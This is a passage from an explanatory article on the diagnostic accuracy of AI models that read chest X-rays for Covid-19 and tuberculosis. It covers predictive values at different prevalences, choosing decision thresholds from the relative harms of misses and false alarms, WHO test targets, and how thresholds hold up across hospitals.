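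The abstract gives different values for PPV and precision, which are the same measure. The precision for Covid-19 in the table of results by class is 90.4% on a balanced set of images and 87.7% on an unbalanced one. So about one positive call in ten was wrong, while the abstract implies one in 25. Sensitivity in the same table is 90.5% and 88.1%, which also does not match the 124 of 129.

If the balanced set held equal numbers of healthy, pneumonia and Covid-19 images, these figures imply false alarms in about 5% of uninfected patients. At 4.8% prevalence, only about half of the positive calls would then be right. Karim and colleagues correctly noted that false alarms make up a smaller share of positive calls when Covid-19 is more common. This raises the PPV, but they applied the point to a number that does not depend on prevalence.

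### Models that lean toward positive calls

The maker of qXR, which the Royal Bolton Hospital adopted, tested it at a prevalence closer to that of a real hospital. Of the 11,479 X-rays in the test set, 515 (4.5%) came from patients with a positive RT-PCR. At its usual threshold, the software had a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 77.5%. That means about 470 correct positive calls and 2,467 false alarms, a PPV of 16%. The NPV was 99.5%.

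The PPV would probably be lower in an emergency department. The company took its uninfected images from before the pandemic, and 9,000 of the 10,964 showed normal lungs. Patients who come in with a cough and a fever are more likely to have abnormal X-rays, which tend to cause false alarms. However, only 1,964 of the uninfected images were abnormal, so at least 503 of the 2,467 false alarms were on normal X-rays.

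Kuo, Chiu and colleagues (2022) examined how prevalence affects PPV in *Multi-center validation of an artificial intelligence system for detection of COVID-19*. Their model, RadGenX, used a threshold chosen to find 90% of infected patients. On X-rays from 5,894 patients in the United States, Italy and Hong Kong, nearly all with respiratory symptoms, it found 79.1% of infected patients at a specificity of 60.5%. To simulate different prevalences, they repeatedly drew 100 infected patients from part of this group, plus enough uninfected patients to reach each prevalence. The PPV was 50.5% when a third of the patients were infected and 8.8% when one in 30 was. The 8.8% looks too high, because the model's overall sensitivity and specificity give 6.5% at that prevalence and would give 8.8% at a prevalence of about 4.5%.

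The same paper compares the model with three radiologists on the 852 X-rays from Granada, half of them from infected patients. The radiologists, by majority vote, found 51.6% of the infected patients and raised four false alarms. RadGenX found 82.9% and raised 184. Among 1,000 patients at 4.8% prevalence, the same rates would give:

| Per 1,000 patients, 48 infected | Infected patients found | False alarms | PPV |
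|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 25 | 9 | 73% |
| RadGenX | 40 | 411 | 9% |

The model finds 15 more infected patients but raises about 400 more false alarms, or 27 for each additional patient found. The radiologists' PPV is uncertain because it depends on only four errors. Their specificity of 99.1% is also far above the 73.3% in Cochrane's studies, so these uninfected patients may have been unusually easy to recognize.

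Kuo and colleagues emphasize the NPV instead, which exceeded 98.5% at every prevalence below 4.5%. They suggest that hospitals could use a negative call to spare patients a PCR test when the virus is rare. But at a prevalence of 4.5%, calling every patient negative without looking at the X-rays would be right 95.5% of the time. Among 1,000 patients at that prevalence, the model would spare about 587 a test, including nine or ten of the 45 who were infected. The NPV doesn't show that the model misses about a fifth of cases, and whether a hospital can accept that depends on how much harm a missed case does there.

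### What to do with a positive call that is probably wrong

A PPV of 12% or 16% is low, but random guessing would give a PPV equal to the prevalence, so that is the baseline for comparison. qXR's 16% was three and a half times the 4.5% prevalence in its test set. COVID-Net's 7% in Glasgow was no higher than the prevalence there, so the patients it flagged were no more likely to have Covid-19 than the average patient in the test.

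The company behind qXR measured its software against the World Health Organization's minimum for community screening tests for tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 1% of the people screened had tuberculosis, a test that only just met this standard would have a PPV of 3%. Such a test can still be useful because a more accurate test follows it.

RT-PCR can do the same for a Covid-19 model. This example uses the human readers' figures at 4.8% prevalence and the swab from pathway B, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98.9%. If the two tests err independently, a positive swab raises a flagged patient's chance of infection from 12% to 92%, and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. Swabbing only the flagged patients takes about nine swabs per case found, compared with 23 if the hospital swabs everyone, but it would find 32 of the 48 infected patients instead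 of 43.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2022) recommend using the Minnesota model alongside confirmatory testing, not as a replacement, in *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)*, their summary of the model for other hospitals. A hospital can follow that advice at almost any PPV, provided it has enough swabs and its staff keep acting on positive calls even when most are wrong. Acting on a positive call without a swab is much harder to justify when the virus is rare. At 4.8% prevalence, a hospital that moved every flagged patient straight to a Covid ward would put 254 uninfected people there with 35 infected ones.

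## Where should the threshold be set?

Whether it is acceptable to isolate about seven uninfected people for each infected one depends on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as harmful, isolating the flagged patients is better than isolating nobody. If it is only twice as harmful, as it may be where every patient with a false alarm is placed on a shared Covid ward, isolating them does more harm than good.

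### The rule for one patient

Let *p* be the probability that a patient is infected, C_FN the harm of a miss and C_FP the harm of a false alarm. A negative call does harm only if the patient is infected, so its expected harm is *p* × C_FN. A positive call does harm only if the patient is uninfected, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The positive call is the better choice when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

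A hospital that considers one missed case as bad as ten false alarms should call a patient positive when the chance of infection is above 1 in 11, or 9%. If it considers a missed case as bad as 40 false alarms, the threshold falls to 2.4%, and if only two, it rises to 33%. It should use 50% only if it considers the two errors equally bad.

Doctors call this reasoning the threshold approach, after *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which compares a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease with thresholds calculated from the benefits and risks of treatment. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the benefit of treating a sick person and the harm of treating a healthy one.

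Both harms are differences in outcome between two courses of action. C_FN is how much worse the outcome is when an infected patient gets a negative call instead of a positive one, which is less than the whole harm of having Covid-19. If staff would put the patient in the same bed either way, C_FN is zero, however ill the patient is.

### The rule on the ROC curve

The formula needs a true probability, and the scores of many Covid-19 models are not probabilities. A hospital can then work from the ROC curve instead. Lowering the threshold a little finds a few more infected patients and flags a few more uninfected ones. It is worth doing as long as the misses avoided outweigh the false alarms added. With *P* for prevalence, the two balance at the point where the slope of the curve equals

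((1 − *P*) / *P*) × (C_FP / C_FN)

An ROC curve is steep on the left, where the threshold is high, and flattens toward the right. The required slope is steeper, and the threshold should therefore be higher, when the virus is rarer or when false alarms do more harm relative to misses.

McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975), in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making*, pointed out that the right cutoff also depends on whether the doctor is measuring harm to health or financial cost, since the two can lead to different answers. For example, a hospital trying to limit spending on swabs may choose a different threshold from one trying to limit infections on the wards.

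### A worked example

This example uses an idealized curve with an AUC of 0.82, the same as Zhang and colleagues' best result. The curve again assumes that scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions of equal width.

If a hospital raises sensitivity from 80% to 95%, specificity drops from about 67% to 36%. Among 1,000 patients at 20.4% prevalence, the hospital finds 31 more infected patients but raises 248 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if one missed case is worse than about eight false alarms. At 4.8% prevalence, it finds seven more infected patients and raises 297 more false alarms, so one missed case must be worse than about 41 false alarms.

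A hospital also has two options that need no model at all: it can treat everyone as infected, or no one. Net benefit puts all the options on one scale. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula, in which *w* is the odds at the threshold probability, equal to C_FP / C_FN:

Net benefit = *Se* × *P* − (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *P*) × *w*

Net benefit is the number of infected patients found, minus a deduction for false alarms, all divided by the total number of patients. If missing an infected patient is considered ten times as bad as a false alarm, every ten false alarms cancel out one infected patient found. Flagging no one has a net benefit of zero. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used this measure to evaluate their rebalanced cancer models.

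The table gives the best operating point on the idealized curve for three cost ratios, with the net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Cost ratio | Best sensitivity | Specificity there | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.4% | 2 | 55% | 88% | 64 | −194 |
| 20.4% | 10 | 92% | 47% | 144 | 124 |
| 20.4% | 40 | 99% | 12% | 185 | 184 |
| 4.8% | 2 | 13% | 99% | 3 | −428 |
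| 4.8% | 10 | 55% | 88% | 15 | −47 |
| 4.8% | 40 | 88% | 54% | 31 | 24 |

At 20.4% prevalence, developers who thought a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm were right to want a sensitivity above 90%, but at 4.8% the same judgment calls for a sensitivity of 55%. The odds against infection are five times as high at the lower prevalence, so a miss would have to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the same threshold.

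The model is least useful at the extremes. When the virus is common and the cost ratio is 40, its benefit over flagging everyone is equivalent to finding one more infected patient per 1,000, so a hospital could do without the model. When the virus is rare and the ratio is two, the best threshold finds six of the 48 infected patients, which is hardly better than not using the model.

For a weaker model with an AUC of 0.70, reaching 95% sensitivity at 4.8% prevalence means flagging about 82% of all patients. Compared with flagging everyone, the model spares 174 uninfected patients per 1,000 screened a false alarm but misses two to three infected ones. That is better than flagging everyone only if a miss is less than about 73 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than flagging no one only if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad. A hospital that chooses 95% sensitivity because it considers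 misses hundreds of times worse than false alarms would do better to isolate everyone without using this model.

Real curves may leave even fewer sensible choices. Take the model from the accuracy comparison that always recognizes 60% of infected patients and cannot distinguish the other 40% from uninfected people. Past 60% sensitivity its ROC curve is a straight line, so detecting each additional infected patient adds the same number of false alarms, about ten at 20.4% prevalence and 50 at 4.8%. If a miss is worse than that many false alarms, the hospital should flag everyone. Otherwise it should flag only the patients with clear signs. A sensitivity of 90% is never the best choice for such a model, however the hospital weighs misses against false alarms.

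### What the usual rules assume

Few developers start from a cost ratio. Many instead choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which on the idealized curve gives 74% sensitivity and 74% specificity. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Among 1,000 patients at 4.8% prevalence, a point of sensitivity is about half an infected patient and a point of specificity is nearly ten uninfected ones, so equal weights imply a cost ratio of about 20. At prevalence *P*, the implied ratio is (1 − *P*) / *P*.

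Others fix sensitivity at 90% or 95% and accept whatever specificity results, as Kuo and colleagues did with RadGenX. Because false alarms play no part in that choice, the implied cost ratio can take any value. The table gives this ratio for the idealized curve with an AUC of 0.82, as the number of extra false alarms the hospital accepts to find one more infected patient at that threshold.

| How the developer sets the threshold | 62% prevalence | 20.4% | 4.8% |
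|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Youden's index | 0.6 | 3.9 | 20 |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 1.4 | 8.9 | 45 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 2.2 | 14 | 72 |

These figures are higher than the averages of eight and 41 for the move from 80% to 95% because each additional infected patient detected adds more false alarms than the one before.

Every rule except accuracy implies that a miss becomes more serious, relative to a false alarm, as the virus becomes rarer. Youden's index implies that a miss is less serious than a false alarm at 62% prevalence and 20 times as serious at 4.8%. The true ratio of harms may rise a little when the virus is rare, because a falsely flagged patient then meets fewer infected people on the Covid ward, but there is no reason for it to rise in proportion to the odds against infection.

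### What WHO asks of a test

A sensible operating point depends on what follows a positive result, as WHO's targets for tests show. The maker of qXR applied WHO's 2014 minimums for tuberculosis, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, to its Covid-19 software. WHO (2025) replaced those figures in August 2025. For Covid-19 antigen tests, which detect proteins of the virus in a swab, WHO recommends at least 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

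The last column of the table compares these minimums with the idealized Covid-19 X-ray model (AUC 0.82), set to the same sensitivity.

| Test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | PPV at 1% prevalence | Specificity of the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, 2014 | 90% | 70% | 3% | 51% |
| Tuberculosis, 2025, single screening test | 90% | 80% | 4% | 51% |
| Tuberculosis, 2025, one of two screening tests in a row | 90% | 60% | 2% | 51% |
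| Tuberculosis, 2025, high-specificity test | 60% | 98% | 23% | 85% |
| Covid-19 antigen test | 80% | 97% | 21% | 67% |

WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) explains where the tuberculosis figures come from. A modeling group required the whole sequence of tests to find at least 60% of the cases in a population, or 50% for the high-specificity test. It also wanted about 5% of the people sent for a confirmatory test to have the disease, because researchers have evaluated those tests at about that prevalence. A share of 5% means 19 unnecessary confirmatory tests for each case, so the requirement limits false alarms.

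The document also explains why WHO became stricter. Developers of tuberculosis tests had traditionally focused more on sensitivity than specificity, because a further test would correct the false alarms. As countries began to screen whole communities, where perhaps 1% of people or fewer have the disease, the cost of those further tests grew. The same argument applies to a Covid-19 model that hospitals keep using after a wave has passed.

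Tuberculosis software that reads chest X-rays shows how demanding the new minimum is. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review by Menon and Koura (2025), reports that qXR reached 93% sensitivity and 75% specificity in adults with symptoms in Karachi. That would satisfy the 2014 target but not the 2025 one for a single test. Another product, CAD4TB, had 68% specificity at 90% sensitivity in Lesotho and South Africa.

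An antigen test needs a much higher specificity because people usually act on the result immediately, by isolating or staying off work. Where there is little transmission, WHO prefers a laboratory test such as RT-PCR, either instead of the antigen test or to confirm a positive result. The British government's *Target product profile* for Covid-19 self-tests in people without symptoms similarly distinguishes between ruling an infection in where it is rare, which takes high specificity, and ruling it out, which takes very high sensitivity. These targets also reflect what the tests can achieve. Antigen tests rarely react to anything but the virus, so a minimum specificity of 97% is realistic for them, and WHO (2025) prequalified its first two in December 2025. At 97% specificity, the idealized X-ray model would find only 28% of infected patients.

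### Radiologists who moved their own threshold

Under this rule, a reader should call X-rays positive more readily as the infection becomes more common. Radiologists at a university hospital in Milan did this in the spring of 2020, apparently without being told to. Andrea Cozzi, Francesco Sardanelli and their team tracked readings in the emergency department over six weeks. Between the first and second halves of that period, the share of patients who were infected rose from 67% to 82%, sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 92.8%, and specificity fell from 67.7% to 53.2%.

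The change in threshold is consistent with the theory. Specificity fell by 14.5 points and sensitivity rose by 12, which at 82% prevalence means about four more infected patients found for each extra false alarm. If the radiologists' impressions of infected and uninfected patients followed bell curves of equal width, their calls imply that they treated a miss as about 0.65 times as bad as a false alarm in both halves. Because this ratio stayed about the same, they moved their threshold by almost exactly the amount that the change in prevalence required. The ratio is surprisingly low for a hospital in the middle of an epidemic, and if a miss is the worse error, they should have called even more patients positive from the start. The estimate is rough because there were only 65 uninfected patients in the first half and 62 in the second.

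In the second half, the radiologists' accuracy was 86%, while calling every patient positive would have been 82% accurate. The researchers still said that the growing accuracy strengthened the X-ray's place as a first examination, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Experience matters in detection of COVID-19 pneumonia*.

Readers seem to be slower to return to a stricter threshold as an epidemic declines. *Diagnostic performance of chest computed tomography during the epidemic wave of COVID-19* covers CT scans, not X-rays, during the first French lockdown. The false positive rate rose from 9% at the peak to 15% in the sixth week and 17% in the eighth. The PPV was 30% six weeks into the lockdown and 6% in the last two weeks. The researchers think radiologists had come to expect Covid-19 during the epidemic, so they took any typical haze as a sign of it and kept doing so as the epidemic declined.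 Under the decision rule, they should have become stricter as the infection became rarer.

An experiment on other lung findings supports the idea that expectation alone can move the threshold. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, radiologists read the same chest images twice with different information about the patients. Their specificity was lower when they believed the patients had a history of cancer than when they believed the patients were visa applicants, and they did not find significantly more disease. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* cites the radiologist Harold Kundel's argument for an effect in the other direction, that readers who rarely see a disease may unconsciously hold back to avoid false positives and so miss more cases. A model's threshold stays the same until someone changes it, so it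 isn't affected by expectations during an epidemic, but it also doesn't adapt when it should.

### Two thresholds with a zone between them

A hospital with swabs can test a patient before choosing between isolation and an open ward. Pauker and Kassirer describe two thresholds for decisions where a test is available. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without further tests. If it is above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Testing is worthwhile only for patients in between.

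Suppose that a false alarm does one unit of harm, a miss ten, and a swab 0.2, for the discomfort and the wait. The swab finds 90% of infections and has a specificity of 98.9%, as in pathway B. For a patient with a chance *p* of infection, the expected harm of swabbing is 0.2 for the swab, plus *p* × 0.1 × 10 for missed infections, plus (1 − *p*) × 0.011 for false positives. Comparing this with the expected harm of calling the patient positive or negative without a swab gives a testing threshold of about 2% and a test-treatment threshold of about 40%. If swabs became so scarce that using one did more than 0.8 units of harm, there would be no range in which swabbing was the best choice, and the single threshold of 9% would apply again.

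For patients who start in the middle zone, a model's output is useful only if it moves some of them into a higher or lower zone. A recent Japanese product can be used to test this, although it analyses photographs of the throat instead of chest X-rays. In *A 3-Tier AI Model for COVID-19 Triage Using Pharyngeal Images*, Okiyama, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a model on throat images and routine clinical information from 2,133 patients. They tested it on 696 other patients with suspected influenza or Covid-19, seen at 26 clinics and hospitals between December 2023 and March 2024. RT-PCR confirmed Covid-19 in 247 of them (35.5%). The model had an AUC of 0.78 and sorted patients into high, medium and low suspicion using two thresholds that the researchers had fixed in advance.

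| Output | Patients | Infected | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86 | 61 | 71% |
| Medium | 507 | 171 | 34% |
| Low | 103 | 15 | 15% |

Counting high and medium as positive gives a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 19.6%. Counting only high as positive gives 24.7% and 94.4%. The 72.8% of patients rated medium have almost the same infection rate as the whole group, so a medium rating gives the doctor almost no information about whether a patient is infected.

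The high output is useful because a patient with a 71% chance of infection is above the test-treatment threshold in the example. Okiyama and colleagues suggest isolating such patients straight away. Their proposal that doctors could treat Covid-19 as excluded after a low output, without a further test, is harder to accept because one in seven of these patients was infected. Under the example's assumptions, a patient with a 15% chance of infection should certainly have a swab. Skipping it would make sense only if a miss did no more harm than about six unnecessary swabs.

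The researchers calculate that 96.7% to 98.4% of low outputs would be right where 5% to 10% of patients are infected. At 5% prevalence, a low output would lower a patient's chance of infection to 1.6%, just under the testing threshold in the example, so advising the patient to skip the swab would be reasonable. That advice would apply to about one patient in five.

A rapid antigen test did far better on the same patients. Among those who came within 72 hours of their first symptoms, it found 187 of 230 infections and raised three false alarms in 400 uninfected people. Okiyama and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because they work at such different operating points. But the antigen test found more than three times the share of infections that the model found at its strict threshold, with fewer false alarms, and no threshold would let the model match it. The comparison is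 somewhat biased towards the antigen test, because the laboratory ran RT-PCR on liquid left over from the same kits. The camera's advantages are that it gives an instant result and hurts less than a nasal swab, with a median pain score of 1 against 3 in an earlier study. At the lower threshold, it would have spared 14.8% of the patients a test.

For the medium group, Okiyama and colleagues leave the decision to the doctor, who should test if a missed case would be serious and may hold off if tests are short or the swab is a burden. The relative weight given to missed cases and false alarms therefore varies by patient. Japan's health ministry approved the model in October 2025 as part of a throat camera, with the three outputs labeled "detected", "detection suspended" and "undetected". A doctor could easily take "undetected" to rule out infection more firmly than a one-in-seven chance of infection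 warrants.

### Are the cost ratios just guesses?

Critics of this approach say nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a breast radiotherapy study that itself uses the method, says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio between them subjective and likely to differ from one clinician or patient to the next. The Covid-19 estimates of two and ten are also rough.

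Every threshold implies a guess about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, even if nobody considered this when choosing it. On the idealized curve, a hospital that uses a threshold as strict as Zhang and colleagues' at 20.4% prevalence is treating a missed case as little worse than one false alarm. Few of the doctors who argued for catching every case would have agreed to that if asked directly. Leaving the guess unstated hides it from the people who could correct it.

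A hospital can also consider a range of threshold probabilities instead of one exact figure. Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed decision curve analysis, which takes consequences into account using only the data on which researchers test a model. The decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, beside the curves for flagging everyone and no one, and readers can look at the part of the range that they find reasonable. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, for example, uses thresholds from 5% to 20%, because 5% is above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation and the researchers thought it would be unreasonable not to act above 20%.

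If a missed Covid-19 case does two to ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold probability is between 33% and 9%. On the idealized curve at 4.8% prevalence, the best sensitivity over that range runs from 13% to 55%, so a hospital can reject a target of 90% or 95% without estimating the ratio more precisely. At 20.4% prevalence, the best sensitivity runs from 55% to 92%, so the hospital has to decide how much harm its false alarms do relative to missed cases.

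The calculation also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which stops being true once the isolation rooms are full. It assumes the same of misses, but a miss does more harm on a transplant ward. If doctors considered a miss as harmful as 40 false alarms on the transplant ward and ten elsewhere in the hospital, the same model at 4.8% prevalence should run at 88% sensitivity on that ward and 55% elsewhere.

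## Does a threshold chosen in one hospital hold in another?

A hospital that has chosen a sensitivity of 90% needs the threshold that gives 90% on its own patients. Usually someone has already chosen a threshold using X-rays from other places. That threshold may still hold, as the fixed threshold of Zhang and colleagues did in all four of their test groups.

A threshold may also fail almost completely at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from an American research hospital. They set a threshold there for each of 12 findings, none of them Covid-19, and then ran the networks on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. At the first hospital, one network found 42.4% of the X-rays with edema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it found 0.8%, one in 121. Its AUC for edema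 was still above 0.82, but its scores were lower there, and nearly all of them fell below the threshold.

### Why scores differ between hospitals

A network's scores change with the X-ray machine's detector and with the software that sharpens the picture and adjusts its contrast. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that in breast screening, one threshold flagged 5.0% of cases on Philips machines and 23.5% on Siemens machines. The software failed to flag 16 of the 115 cancers that screening had detected, 12 of them on Philips images. A software update can cause a similar problem within one hospital. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023), a simulated update that made mammograms sharper immediately upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

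Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. The Minnesota model gave higher scores to patients with severe Covid-19, so the same threshold detects a larger share of infected patients in a hospital where people arrive late in their illness. A threshold that worked in Lombardy would miss most infected patients in the Qatari clinics, where far fewer X-rays showed signs of the disease.

Other diseases among the patients screened cause false alarms. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested this for tuberculosis with four general models that link images to text. They scored the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays against 800 from healthy people, and then against 800 from people with other illnesses. The AUC fell for all four models, by 0.075 to 0.306. The largest drop, from 0.953 to 0.647, was in the model that did best against healthy people. These models had no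 special training for tuberculosis, so a dedicated product might lose less, but the task was also much harder in the Leeds tests of Covid-19 models when other pneumonias were present.

Even if a model scores patients just as before, a change in prevalence alters the threshold a hospital should use. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examined 30 medical image tasks, advises estimating the local prevalence, recalibrating the scores, and only then setting the decision rule. Suppose a model's scores match the true probability of infection when half of patients are infected. A hospital that counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm should call patients positive above a 9% chance of infection. That chance corresponds to a score of 0.28 at the 20.4% prevalence of Minnesota's first week, and 0.66 at the 4.8% of early 2021.

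### What a new threshold can repair

If all scores shift by the same amount, the model still ranks patients as well as before, and shifting the threshold by that amount restores the old results. If the model ranks patients less well than before, its AUC falls and every threshold gives a worse trade-off. The table shows both cases on the idealized curve.

| Situation in the new hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity |
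|---|---|---|
| Same as the old hospital, AUC 0.82 | 80% | 67% |
| All scores half a standard deviation lower, old threshold | 63% | 83% |
| All scores half a standard deviation lower, threshold reset | 80% | 67% |
| AUC down to 0.70, threshold reset | 80% | 46% |

In a new setting, a model often has both an unsuitable threshold and a poor ability to separate people with the disease from those without it. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) tested a tuberculosis model on localizer images, the flat overview pictures that a CT scanner takes before the main scan. The old threshold of 0.350 gave a sensitivity of 16.6% and a specificity of 98.8%. A new threshold of 0.111 gave 61.2% and 71.7%. The new threshold found far more of the patients, but it also gave false alarms in more than a quarter of people without the disease. Changing the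 threshold did not change the AUC, which was 0.719. The researchers also chose the new threshold on the same images they used to evaluate it, which makes the result look better than it should.

Sometimes a model performs so poorly on images from elsewhere that changing the threshold would help very little. Akhtar and colleagues trained a conventional network that reached an AUC of 0.999 on images from its own collection but 0.629 on two others. No threshold would have made COVID-Net useful in Glasgow.

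The best test of resetting a threshold for Covid-19 screening used blood tests and vital signs, not X-rays. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, trained neural networks on emergency patients at four English hospital trusts and tried each network at the other trusts in three ways: unchanged, with its threshold reset on local patients to reach 85% sensitivity, and with further training on local data. The table gives the average sensitivity on patients set aside for testing.

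| Trust | Unchanged | Threshold reset | Further training | Infected patients available for resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 145 |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 439 |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 93 |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 30 |

Resetting the threshold produced most of the gain in sensitivity. The AUC stayed at 0.86 to 0.92, so catching more cases also meant more false alarms. Further training raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, and it requires access to the network's internal weights, which a company may not give. Oxford still fell short of 85% after the reset, perhaps because the threshold was reset on patients from the first wave and tested on patients from the second. The Bedfordshire test included only 29 infected patients, too few to show much either way.

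### The Munich thresholds

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, worked out separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients at a university hospital in Munich. The team included staff of the imaging company Siemens Healthineers, and the software was not yet on sale. The software looked for four findings, including consolidation that suggests pneumonia, but not for Covid-19 itself.

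Even within the same hospital, the default threshold did not suit both inpatients and outpatients. At that threshold, sensitivity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 76.3% in inpatients and 46.8% in outpatients.

The team estimated how many cases each threshold would find using 563 X-rays, selected to include plenty of disease and all read by six radiologists and trainees. To estimate how many alerts each threshold would raise, they ran the software on the hospital's 15,786 routine upright X-rays from 2018, most of which nobody had to read again. They then lowered the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity raised the alert rate by more than one point. To check the outcome, a different radiologist read 400 of the routine X-rays, 200 from each group.

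This gave a much lower threshold than the maker's for consolidation in outpatients. The last two columns apply the results to 1,000 outpatients, of whom 235 would have a consolidation if the rate were the same as in the checked sample.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's, 0.185 | 53.2% | 86.9% | 18.2% | 125 | 100 |
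| Munich inpatient, 0.090 | 80.9% | 68.0% | 40.3% | 190 | 245 |
| Munich outpatient, 0.044 | 97.9% | 29.4% | 69.9% | 230 | 540 |

At the maker's threshold, the software missed almost half of the consolidations. Lowering the threshold to 0.090 adds about two false alarms for each extra case found. Lowering it further to 0.044 adds more than seven for each extra case, and the software then flags 70% of all outpatients.

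The rule proposed by Rudolph and colleagues seems to pick the same threshold as Youden's index when both are applied to the same patients, although they present it as an improvement because it takes prevalence into account. The alert rate is the sensitivity times the prevalence, plus the false alarm rate times the share of patients without the disease. If one more point of sensitivity raises the alert rate by exactly one point, it must also raise the false alarm rate by one point, whatever the prevalence, and this is where Youden's index reaches its maximum. The rule gives a different answer only because it takes the sensitivity from one set of patients and the alert rate from another.

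That mixture is also the rule's weak point. In the checked outpatients, the last reduction in the threshold raised sensitivity by 17 percentage points and the alert rate by 30, so the rule should have stopped earlier. The selected X-rays probably made it go too far, because their reference standard counted a finding as present even if a reader had marked it "unlikely", and such faint findings lower the threshold. The checked sample included only 47 outpatients with a consolidation, so the exact point at which the rule should have stopped is uncertain. The team describes its threshold as the furthest anyone could justify going, which is fairer than calling it "optimized".

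For nodules in inpatients, the same method gave a higher threshold, so lowering every threshold would have been a mistake here. Raising the threshold from 0.089 to 0.186 cut the alert rate from 38.7% to 22.0% and increased specificity from 68.3% to 82.0%, while sensitivity stayed at 90.9%. The sample had only 11 such nodules, and the software found ten of them at either threshold.

### A threshold from the literature

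The survey in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) screened adults and teenagers for tuberculosis at mobile camps in rural South Africa. The software, CAD4TB, scored each X-ray from 0 to 100, and people who scored above the threshold gave sputum for testing. Based on published studies, the team chose a threshold of 60, which was supposed to find more than 80% of active tuberculosis cases.

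The team first tried the software on 1,090 people. It flagged 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist later read as abnormal. Staff had sent 131 people with abnormal lungs home without a sputum test. They later collected samples from 109 of these people at home but never reached the other 22. The team then lowered the threshold to 25, which caught 84.8% of the abnormal X-rays at a specificity of 65.7%.

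An abnormal X-ray does not always mean tuberculosis, so the pilot does not prove that the published sensitivity was wrong. The main survey is stronger evidence that it was. The median score among the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis was 63, so a threshold of 60 would have found little more than half of them. Earlier evaluations mostly covered patients who came to clinics because they felt ill, whereas 79% of the cases in the survey had no symptoms.

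Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, found a similar gap when they screened 52,835 people for tuberculosis in Uganda with qXR. The estimated sensitivity was 79.1% at the maker's threshold of 0.5 and 89.9% at a threshold of 0.1. The risk at a given score also varied by age and sex. Men under 40 had a 2% chance of a positive sputum test at a score of 0.47, while women aged 40 and over reached that chance only at 0.89. Separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity, a small gain for the added complexity.

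### Software that the hospital cannot adjust

All of these teams could see the scores and move the threshold, but many hospitals cannot. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in Ankara compared two commercial products on 1,707 X-rays, checking the results against CT scans of the same patients. Covid-19 was not among the findings they assessed. They ran both products at the makers' default thresholds because scores and adjustable settings were not available for both.

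The two products' default thresholds balanced sensitivity and specificity very differently. For pleural effusion, the first product found 91.3% of the patients with a visible effusion at a specificity of 87.1%, and the second found 60.5% at 95.5%. For a collapsed lung, the second product flagged X-rays more readily than the first. It found 17 of 20 cases, but only 4% of its positive calls were right, which means roughly 400 false alarms. The sensitivity is unreliable with so few cases, but the large number of false alarms is clear. Without the product's scores, nobody in Ankara could tell whether a higher threshold would have removed most of them or whether the product ranked these X-rays badly.

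One product's sensitivity also depended heavily on the type of X-ray. For effusion, it was 72.3% on standard images and 44.7% on those from portable machines, while the other product's fell by only three points. Hospitals used portable machines for many Covid-19 patients, so a threshold checked on standard images could have failed on the isolation ward.

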